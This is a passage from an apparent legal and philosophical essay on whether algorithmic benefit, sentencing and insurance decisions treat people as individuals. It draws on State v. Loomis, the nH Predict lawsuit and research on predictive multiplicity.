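Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *'We are all Different'*, proposed that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. Ana's office fails this test because one phone call would have revealed both the back wages and the hospital stay, which she had every reason to mention. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that a decision-maker may ignore facts that aren't worth the effort of collecting. They add that an automated process may fail even this standard if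 it stops people from volunteering facts that would take almost no effort to collect.

This account sets no minimum standard for how good the information has to be. If Ana's employer had gone bankrupt and left no records, the score might be the best information the office could get. The office could then stop her benefit on a 62% chance and still have treated her as an individual. The account also implies that an office fails to treat her as an individual if it ignores her ethnicity when ethnicity would improve the prediction. Discrimination law often forbids officials to use ethnicity, but for other reasons.

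Benjamin Eidelson (2015) argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that we should respect people's role in shaping their own lives. On his view, we should give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices a person has made, and not assume she must choose as others like her do. This explains what is wrong with counting Ana's late reports against her. Other people may have reported late because they were careless or had something to hide, but Ana did not choose to be ill, and years of punctual reports would be better evidence of her habits. Some law reflects a similar idea. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that many US states limit how far car insurers may count "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse, even though these may help predict claims. Bell likewise thinks that government should reward or penalize people for their conduct and not for traits such as family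 history.

However, respect for choices is less relevant to the back wages. Whether Ana's March income was one month's pay or three is a bookkeeping question that doesn't depend on her choices.

A third proposal, made by David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), concerns whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. The number of unpaid seats at the rodeo is not sensitive, because it would have been almost the same if the spectator in court had bought a ticket. A guard's testimony that he saw the spectator climb the fence is sensitive, because the guard would probably have seen nothing if the spectator had paid. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also point out that if organizers could win against anyone in the stands, buying a ticket would protect nobody,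 so people would have less reason to buy one.

Ana's payroll record is sensitive evidence, because it would have looked different if she had earned the whole sum in March. Her score is harder to classify. If it is high mainly because of her income, it responds to something connected with an overpayment, although it cannot distinguish one month's wages from three. If it is high mainly because of the late reports, it would have been the same whether or not the office had overpaid her. When the model is opaque, the office may not know which kind of evidence it has, though it could get some idea by rerunning the model without the late reports.

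Insisting on sensitive evidence can lead to more mistakes. A court might have to reject a statistical estimate that is right 95% of the time and accept an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. Someone who cares only about accuracy will find that hard to defend. Sensitivity and accuracy hardly conflict for Ana's office, because the payroll record is more sensitive and more accurate than the score.

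### When the law accepts a general rule

American courts do not demand an individual finding on every point. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for Social Security disability benefits in 1979. To decide whether she could still find work, officials used a grid that, as Bell explains, gave a yes-or-no answer for each combination of age, education and capacity for physical exertion. The grid classed people like Campbell as able to work, so she got no benefits. A federal appeals court sided with her because officials had not named any specific jobs she could do.

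In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the grid, even though the statute called for individual decisions based on evidence from a hearing. Justice Powell distinguished Campbell's abilities, which an official had assessed after hearing evidence, from whether the national economy had jobs for people with those abilities. The second question was not unique to her, so the agency could settle it once, by regulation. Before the grid, experts testified about jobs at individual hearings and sometimes gave different answers about similar applicants. Campbell could also have argued that the grid did not fit her, because the regulations required officials to consider a person's particular limitations if the grid did not describe them accurately.

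On this reasoning, an agency might well use a learned model to work out how many jobs exist for people with given abilities. But Ana's office uses its model to decide whether her employer paid her for one month or three, which is a fact about her that no regulation could settle in advance.

The Social Security agency lost a later case, *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), because it had left out individual assessment for children. It paid disability benefits to a child only if the child's condition matched or was medically equal to one on its list. Adults with unlisted conditions could still qualify based on an assessment of what they were able to do, but children could not. Several well-known conditions, including Down syndrome, had no separate entry on the list. The Supreme Court held that the agency's approach to children violated the statute, which then covered any child with an impairment as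 severe as one that would disable an adult.

The Constitution sometimes requires an individual finding even if the legislature would prefer a general rule. Illinois law presumed that unmarried fathers were unfit to raise their children, so when the mother of Peter Stanley's children died, the state took the children without a hearing on his fitness. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), Justice White wrote that presumptions are "always cheaper and easier than individualized determination". He accepted that most unmarried fathers might be unsuitable parents and that Stanley might be one of them, but held that Stanley was entitled to a hearing.

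Legislatures have much more freedom when they decide who qualifies for public money. Congress denied survivors' benefits to most people who had married a worker less than nine months before the worker died, because some might have married a dying person to get the benefits. In *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld this rule without requiring officials to ask whether a particular widow's marriage was genuine. A legislature could probably also adopt a blunt rule that counts wages in the month they arrive, regardless of when they were earned, and Ana would then lawfully lose her benefit.

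Her office has no such rule and is using a statistical pattern to guess whether she broke a different one. Bell thinks this could be unlawful in itself, and cites *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998). The labor board's announced standard allowed a company to question a union's majority if it reasonably doubted that most workers still supported the union. In practice, the board demanded proof that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell thinks a learned model does much the same, because it creates its own standard and applies it consistently without anyone announcing it.

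### A risk score at sentencing

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from data on other offenders. Loomis scored high on every measure. The judge mentioned the scores in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

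Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process. He said he could not check their accuracy because the tool's developer kept its calculations secret. He also argued that his sentence was not individualized, because the scores relied on group data, and he objected that the tool took account of the defendant's sex.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments. It thought Loomis could check the answers that had gone into his scores, and that considering sex made the tool more accurate. It conceded that he might have had a good argument about individualized sentencing if the score had been the determinative factor. But the trial judge had also considered other factors, such as Loomis's record, and said he would have given the same sentence without the scores.

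The court did not allow judges to use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when they ask whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not decisive and they explain what else supports the sentence. These uses are difficult to keep apart, since a defendant whom the judge thinks too risky to supervise in the community usually goes to prison. The court also required written warnings in any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores:

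- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
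- The developer designed it to help prison and probation authorities after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

The court accepted much of the objection that using a score means judging people by others like them when it required the warning about groups. It allowed the score because the sentence did not depend on it, but this reasoning leaves the score's purpose unclear.

Ana can show that the office did not overpay her, but Loomis could not show in 2013 that he would commit no crime in 2020. Bell thinks that learned systems are very good at prediction but offer little insight into disputed past events. He compares this to lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where a study may show that a chemical raises a population's risk of disease without showing that it caused the plaintiff's illness. Where a law calls for a prediction, there may be no sensitive evidence, and an individual assessment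 can at most use more of what is known about the person. Loomis, for example, might have told the judge about a job offer or a family willing to take him in.

Others object to imprisoning people on the basis of predictions, however accurate. Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate about COMPAS has focused on racial disparities, after ProPublica found that the tool's false alarm rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. He asks whether COMPAS would be just without this disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, a concern close to Eidelson's that more data would not resolve.

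### Health insurers and group data

Wisconsin's warning about group data only informs judges, but some lawmakers and regulators have restricted health insurance decisions that rely on such data.

The federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. Since January 2024, these plans have had to consider a patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which wrote the rule, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end care based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

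California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from basing a decision "solely on a group dataset". The software must use the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the statute mainly protects people with other kinds of insurance.

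Schauer's reply raises a difficulty for the ban on relying "solely on a group dataset". An insurer could argue that the ban covers almost no models, because even a crude one takes a few facts about the patient, such as her age and diagnosis. Critics could argue that it covers almost every learned system, because the weights come entirely from past cases. The federal guidance avoids this problem by specifying what the plan has to do. The plan may consult the forecast, but it must also reassess the patient.

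### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over such forecasts concerns UnitedHealth, a large US insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a new patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care she will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had let the tool override doctors.

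The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and about 90% of those who did won. Of 1,000 refusals, that would be 2 appeals and slightly fewer than 2 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong, and patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

A more telling allegation is that staff had little room to depart from the forecast. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each stay and not just to the average, a forecast of 20 days would have left a margin of about five hours. Staff could then have read a patient's whole file and still been unable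 to act on most of what they found.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), its lawyers wrote that "physician medical directors, not AI" had made the decisions. No court has yet ruled on who is right.

The court hearing Lokken v. UnitedHealth may never rule on whether a comparison with six million patients can count as an individual assessment. Lokken's care ended before the federal rule requiring individual assessment took effect, and in 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the main question is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could win or lose on that question whether or not the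 forecasts were accurate.

This also affects what the plaintiffs may find out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI review board and of how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract dispute. Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company got an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents.

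The plaintiffs have since argued that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to cover a kind of claims review that they did not get (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth sought to raise the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long, but on September 1 the court let it add the defense (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

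Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and told both sides to propose new deadlines. Humana, which also uses nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

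### More fields on the form

An agency or insurer might hope to avoid these disputes by giving its model more facts about each person. Suppose Ana's office adds a box for back wages. Of the 100 claims that scored about 0.62, 20 turn out to involve back wages, and auditors had found an overpayment in only 2 of those. The other 80 claims therefore contain the remaining 60 overpayments. The new scores are roughly

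2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 with back wages, and 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 without.

Ana now keeps her benefit, and the office wrongly stops payment on 20 of the original 100 claims instead of 38, but it also misses 2 overpayments. This is an improvement, but the 20 people it still gets wrong now score 0.75 instead of 0.62. The office appears to have stronger evidence against them, although nothing about them has changed. One of them might have an employer who reported the wrong figure, and the form still has no box for that.

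The office could keep adding boxes, but each one helps only if there are enough past cases to learn from. In an example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, an insurer can learn that people who live near a badly designed intersection have more accidents only if it has data on enough of those people. If one claim in 5,000 involves both back wages and a recent hospital stay, an office with 50,000 audited claims has about ten examples, too few to predict much about another such claim.

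Adding more boxes also intrudes further on claimants' privacy. To let the model take account of hospital stays, the office would have to ask every claimant about their health or get the information from hospitals. If Ana can explain why her reports were late, only she has to disclose anything, and only when it matters.

Additional inputs therefore bring a model closer to individual assessment only for circumstances that its designers anticipated and that are common enough for it to learn from. These inputs make the score a better guide to which claims the office should question. When a benefit depends on a fact about the claimant, as Ana's does, the claimant must also be able to add facts that nobody anticipated, and the decision-maker must be free to set the score aside because of them. The decision-maker could be an official or, in principle, software that can read the letter from Ana's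 employer. Experiments have tested whether human reviewers actually use this freedom.

Inviting someone to add facts is not always enough either. If the office had written to Ana while she was in hospital, she might not have answered, and it would have learned nothing about her wages from her silence. The office could still have checked the payroll record before stopping her benefit.

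## Equally accurate models that decide the same case differently

Ana's office froze its model, so two claims with the same entries always get the same score, and the office might expect to pass the consistency test easily. But it could instead have trained an equally accurate model that would have let Ana keep her benefit. Computer scientists use the term "predictive multiplicity" when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions.

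Suppose the office tests this by training 100 models, each on a different random sample of its audited claims. All 100 are about equally accurate on claims kept out of the training. Sixty of them, including the one the office happened to install, would stop Ana's benefit, and the other 40 would not.

### Why equally good models disagree

Training usually begins from random weights, and a number called the random seed determines which ones. With a different seed, the same method can produce a different formula. The formula also depends on which claims the auditors happened to check, and on developers' choices, such as which facts to use and how to fill in fields that claimants left blank.

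None of this would matter much if every model made the same mistakes, but two models can be wrong equally often about different people. Here is a small example from Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recast as benefit claims. An office has 100 past claims and knows whether each claimant's income rose and whether her hours rose. There was an overpayment if only one of them rose, and none if both or neither did. The office wants a simple model that gives points for each rise and stops the benefit if the total reaches a cut-off. No such model gets all four kinds of claim right, but four different models get three of them right:

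| Past claims (25 of each) | Overpaid? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rose | No | continue | continue | continue | stop (wrong) |
| Only hours rose | Yes | stop | stop | continue (wrong) | stop |
| Only income rose | Yes | stop | continue (wrong) | stop | stop |
| Both rose | No | stop (wrong) | continue | continue | continue |

All four models are 75% accurate, yet any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 claims. For every kind of claim, at least one model would stop the benefit and at least one would continue it. Models A and D would each stop the benefits of 25 people whom the office had paid correctly, while B and C would each miss 25 overpayments.

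A more flexible model could get all of these claims right, but real cases are noisier. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that noise in the world produces many good models. If the recorded facts only partly determine whether there was an overpayment, many different rules will predict it about equally well.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

To measure the disagreement, Marx and colleagues start with the model that the office would normally use. They then consider the set of all models whose error rate is at most ε higher, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. Researchers often call this the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. For each model *h* in the set, let *d*ᵢ(*h*) be 1 if it disagrees with the office's model about person *i*, and 0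 if it agrees. With *n* people,

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ *d*ᵢ(*h*)

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ(*h*).

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the office switched to a single other model in the set. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two models can give a person different yes-or-no predictions only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed ε plus twice the error rate of the office's model. If that model is wrong about 20% of claims and ε is 1%, switching models could change at most 41% of the decisions.

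Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for models trained on data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored. With a tolerance of 1%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. These figures came from a search designed to find every conflict. When the researchers trained 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, ambiguity in the same COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%. An office that sees little disagreement among the few models it tries therefore can't conclude that equally accurate models rarely disagree.

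Ambiguity counts a person as affected whether one model dissents or 40 do. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure for each individual, called self-consistency. It is the probability that two models agree about a person when the same training process produced both from different samples of data. If *B*₁ of *B* models would stop a benefit and *B*₀ would continue it,

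self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ ÷ (*B*(*B* − 1)).

Ana's self-consistency is 1 − 2·60·40/(100·99), or about 0.52, because 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs of the 100 models disagree about her. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly, so hers is close to the minimum. It would be 0.90 if 95 of the 100 models agreed.

Ana's score of 0.62 is one model's estimate, whereas the 60 votes against her are the number of models, out of 100, that scored her at or above the cut-off. The other 40 scored her below it. If all 100 had given her exactly 0.62, her self-consistency would be 1, but the office would still often be wrong about people with that score. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) adds a measure that also runs the models on slightly altered versions of a person's data. It could show whether a few euros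 more or less would change the models' votes on Ana.

The number of people affected by multiplicity depends heavily on the task. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models of a common type on the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their outcome was effectively random, depending on which model was used. In Adult, an older dataset, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

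### How much disagreement recent studies found

A review, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), found 80 papers that dealt closely with the subject, but many used standard research datasets and had little to do with systems in use. An exception is *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), which studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. RisCanvi's ratings inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo collected records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 and used them to train possible replacements for the tool. These models predicted whether a person would return to prison for a new crime within five years.

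These replacements were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights. Singh and Castillo looked for ones that came within 1% of the best error rate and had similar error rates across age, sex and nationality. They ended up with 78 models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

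To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average agreement that is mathematically possible. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, each of them disagrees with each of the *K* − *r* models that are right, so *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree. The total is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the part of μ after the decimal point. Then

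average self-consistency ≥ 1 − (μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)) ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1)/2).

In the same test, simple models trained without regard to group differences were wrong about roughly 35% of people. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula gives a minimum agreement of about 0.54. The real models agreed far more than that because their errors largely overlapped, which is good for consistency but not for the people whom all the models misjudged.

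Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have ruled out many models that would have disagreed. They also measured agreement only among the models their search found, so another good model might have given a different result for some of the people on whom all 78 agreed.

Each of these 78 models is a list of points that anyone could read, but their weights varied considerably even where their predictions agreed. Multiplicity is therefore a different problem from opacity. A prisoner who understood all 78 might still find no reason why a particular one should decide her case.

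Models that differ only in their random seed can disagree on many cases or very few. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm et al., 2025) tested this in medical image classification. Its main experiment covered five kinds of image and four types of model, with 50 models trained for each combination that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. With one type of model, at least one of the 50 gave a different answer from the rest on only 1.2% of blood cell images. With another type, this happened on 50% of breast ultrasound images.

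The breast ultrasound data had only 546 training images and 156 final test images. With so few test images, even large differences in accuracy could be due to luck. By the study's main statistical test, a cautious one, only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were clearly worse than the best of their group. "Equally accurate" may therefore mean only that nobody has tested the models enough to tell which is better. Better models can also reduce the disagreement. When a larger model improved accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

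Developers can also affect multiplicity when they prepare the data, even through choices that seem routine. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) deleted some values from training data and filled the gaps by methods such as using the average or copying from similar records. They trained 100 models on each version of the data and kept those that met a fixed standard. In data used to predict people's incomes, the remaining models disagreed about 14% to 24% of people, depending on the method used to fill the gaps. The official who approves a model would probably never hear about such a choice.

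Ganesh and colleagues also found that disagreement can be lower when the training data make the two outcomes harder to tell apart, because fewer models then meet the standard. Low disagreement therefore does not guarantee that the data are good.

### Whether an office needs a reason to prefer one model

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists the lack of real-world case studies as a limitation of its legal discussion, so the law on this question has to be inferred from general rules. Those rules apply differently to the office's choice of a model, which it made once for everyone, and to its decision to stop Ana's benefit.

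An agency doesn't have to prove that its choice was the only reasonable one. If several models were equal in every legally relevant respect, picking one at random would resemble the Idaho clerk's coin toss between tied candidates. But equally accurate models may differ in other ways. Model A in the example wrongly stops 25 people's benefits, while Model B wrongly stops none. An office that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference, and a court applying *State Farm* could find that the office had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

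Equally accurate models can also differ in how they affect protected groups. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a system disadvantages one group, there is almost always a less discriminatory one that performs equally well. One question in American disparate impact law is whether a practice with such an effect is justified or necessary. The paper argues that a system is hardly either if its developers could have found an equally accurate and fairer one with reasonable effort. It proposes that the law require employers, lenders and housing providers to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory systems.

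According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, when there are very many good complex models, simpler models that are also accurate tend to exist. In the Catalan study, the simple scoring systems did about as well as a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. An office that defends an opaque model for its accuracy should therefore be able to say that it looked for a simple one.

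These comparisons narrow the choice but may leave more than one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 models were still nearly tied. Choosing among such models without a further reason is probably lawful, much as an agency may set an age limit at 60 without proving that 61 would be worse.

Ana's case is harder for the office to defend. The office applies one model to everybody, so it does not treat two people with identical files differently, as officials could in Judulang's case. But Judulang also won because a rule that could be applied uniformly depended on something irrelevant to the merits. Ana can argue that the random sample used to train the model was just as irrelevant to whether the office had overpaid her. The office can reply that the model based her score on her own income and hours, and that the sample mattered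 only because those facts left her near the cut-off.

Anyone who gives that reply concedes that the evidence against Ana was weak. The office has to find that it overpaid her, and its cut-off is supposed to mark how much evidence is enough. If 40 of 100 equally good models score her below the cut-off, one model's score above it is poor support for the finding. The duty to give reasons already covers whether the evidence supports the decision, so Ana can use multiplicity to challenge the finding without a separate legal test. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) likewise suggests that someone who was refused a loan may have grounds to question the refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the application.

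If the score only sends Ana's file to an auditor, her complaint about multiplicity is much weaker, even though 40 of the models would not have selected her.

### Accuracy for individuals under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". If accuracy means the share of test cases that a model gets right, Ana's 100 models comply equally well or badly. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a broader reading:

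1. The European Commission has told the bodies that write technical standards to understand accuracy as a system's ability to perform its task, and not to confuse this with statistical accuracy.
2. The act requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to document degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Where appropriate, the provider must also tell the organizations that use the system how it performs for them.
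3. If equally accurate models strongly disagree about a person, they cannot make a reliable prediction about that person.
4. Measuring this disagreement is therefore one way for providers to comply.

The second step is open to two objections. The act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that it complies by reporting error rates for, say, men and women. A developer writing the documentation also cannot know who will claim benefits three years later. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge the second objection and suggest that providers give the benefits office a tool to check each new claimant.

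The tool would calculate a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. Ana's is 40/100, or 0.40, and the maximum is 0.5. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that offices involve a person in cases with a high ratio, but accept that this goes beyond what the act now requires of organizations that use AI systems.

Such a tool might need fairly little computation. On the COMPAS data, an exhaustive search of one restricted type of model found more than two million good models, which made conflicting predictions for 52% of people. Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicts for 48% by training only 500 models in the usual way. They got the best results by varying the training data as well as the models' settings.

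However, the results depend on which models count as comparable. In an experiment with employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. A provider could reasonably object that such models are not equally good, and a stricter limit would probably reduce the conflict found between models.

Ana would gain little directly even if regulators accepted the proposal. The documentation goes to the authorities and the office, not to claimants, and the duty does not yet apply to systems like hers. But if the office had seen her conflict ratio, it could no longer claim not to know how unreliable her score was.

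### Averaging the models

Ana's office could keep many models and follow the majority. If the models split 60–40 against her, the office would still stop her benefit, but the decision would at least be repeatable. If each new model has a 60% chance of deciding against Ana, a majority of 101 new models would do so about 98% of the time.

The vote makes the outcome stable without adding any evidence about her. Forty percent of the models still disagree, and nobody will see that if the office reports only the result. Voting also helps little when the models split evenly on a person, since a new set of models could easily produce the opposite majority. Singh and Castillo note that a combination of many models is harder to interpret than one simple model.

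Developers can also reconcile models directly. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a method that finds the kinds of cases on which two models differ substantially and adjusts their predictions to bring them closer. Some such corrections reduce accuracy to increase agreement.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

Cooper and colleagues would let the models decide a case only when enough of them agree, and would pass other cases to a different process, such as a human decision. They used a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, which requires at least 86 of 100 models to agree, so Ana's case would go to an official.

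Abstaining from some cases can make the remaining automated decisions much more accurate. In the Adult data, a single model misclassified 17% of people. When Cooper and colleagues combined models and allowed them to abstain, the error rate fell to 8% among the people who were classified. It would have been close to 40% among those left unclassified.

Abstaining can leave many cases undecided. In the COMPAS data, almost half of the people would have fallen below the 0.75 minimum. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by combining models into groups and comparing the groups' votes, but in the Adult data this raised the error rate from 8% to 14%. A stricter rule would abstain whenever any comparable model disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. By Marx and colleagues' estimate of ambiguity,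 officials would have to decide 44% of the COMPAS cases themselves.

Abstaining when models disagree cannot catch mistakes that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues let small groups of models classify an image only if they were unanimous. This generally made the classifications more stable and accurate, but for chest X-rays the models still agreed on some wrong answers. If all 100 of Ana's models misread back wages in the same way, they would agree and the office would see no reason to check.

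The office would also need to keep paying people while they wait for a decision, or the delay could leave them without income. Sending a case to an official helps only if the official decides it better than the models would, which experiments on human reviewers could test.

### Giving each person the most favorable prediction

A third option is to resolve disagreement in the person's favor. Marx and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2019, and Singh and Castillo tested it by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of their 78 models produced. They relied on the criminal-law principle that doubt should favor the defendant, and reasoned that some doubt is always present because Spanish law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behavior.

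For people released in 2019, the results were as follows:

| System | People who did not reoffend but were rated as likely to | Reoffenders it missed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| The complex method the audit recommended | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple models trained without regard to group differences | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Among the 1,881 people, the lowest-score policy would have produced roughly 200 fewer false alarms than the simple models in the third row and missed roughly 75 more reoffenders. Some of the difference may come from the 78 models rather than the policy. But Singh and Castillo also compared the policy with averaging the same models and with picking one at random for each person, and the policy had the best balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to reoffenders and others.

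Taking the lowest score may work less well elsewhere. Most of the people in the test did not reoffend, which favors a lenient policy. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because the researchers could not yet know who would stay out of prison for five years. That probably made the models overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score would have partly corrected this.

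The policy also becomes more lenient as the office adds models. Suppose 5% of the models an office might train would continue a certain person's benefit. If it trains five models, the chance that at least one would continue the benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If it trains 100, the chance is over 99%. The number of models is therefore a policy choice, and an office would need to fix and justify it in advance. When there are fewer places than applicants, not every applicant can get the most favorable result, and some writers propose lotteries for such cases.

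Under this policy Ana would keep her benefit, because 40 models decide in her favor. But so would many people the office had overpaid. Payroll records can show who was overpaid, so the office has good reason to check those records when the models disagree. The case for giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt is stronger, because no record can show whether they will reoffend.

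## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it falls on

A court can set aside an arbitrary decision without asking whether it morally wronged anyone, but legislators considering extending the legal tests to employers and lenders need to answer that question. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that a single arbitrary decision is usually not morally wrong. They think arbitrariness becomes wrong when one system, or several systems trained on the same data, excludes a person from many opportunities. As a remedy, they propose making some decisions more random.

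### Purple shoelaces

Suppose an employer interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman go through what a rejected applicant might mean by calling this arbitrary:

1. She could not have predicted it. If the employer advertised other criteria and she relied on them, she may have a grievance, but only because the employer misled her.
2. The employer followed no rule. Software does follow a rule, though perhaps one that nobody understands. An explanation could help her correct false data, do better next time or detect racial discrimination. Creel and Hellman accept these reasons for explanations, but think they have little to do with arbitrariness.
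3. The rule did no good for her or for the public. This would wrong her only if the employer had a duty to serve those interests, and then the wrong would be the breach of that duty.
4. The rule did not even serve the employer's own aims. Creel and Hellman think this is what people usually mean. One mistake does not prove it, because every selection method makes mistakes. She has to show that, on the evidence available, the employer could have chosen a better method.

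The fourth complaint implies that the employer owes applicants a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to accept such a duty. They give the same answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. People are alike only with respect to some purpose, so software that accepts one good worker and rejects another merely serves the employer's purpose less well than it could.

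Rejecting someone because of her race does wrong her, but it would do so even if it were profitable.

The applicant could answer the fourth reply by saying that the employer should not have imposed a serious loss on her for nothing, which is different from saying that it should look after its profits. An employer with a sensible rule can point to some benefit that outweighs her disappointment, but this employer cannot. Creel and Hellman agree that people should take others' interests into account, so they need to explain why that never rules out a pointless rejection.

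### From one employer to a whole sector

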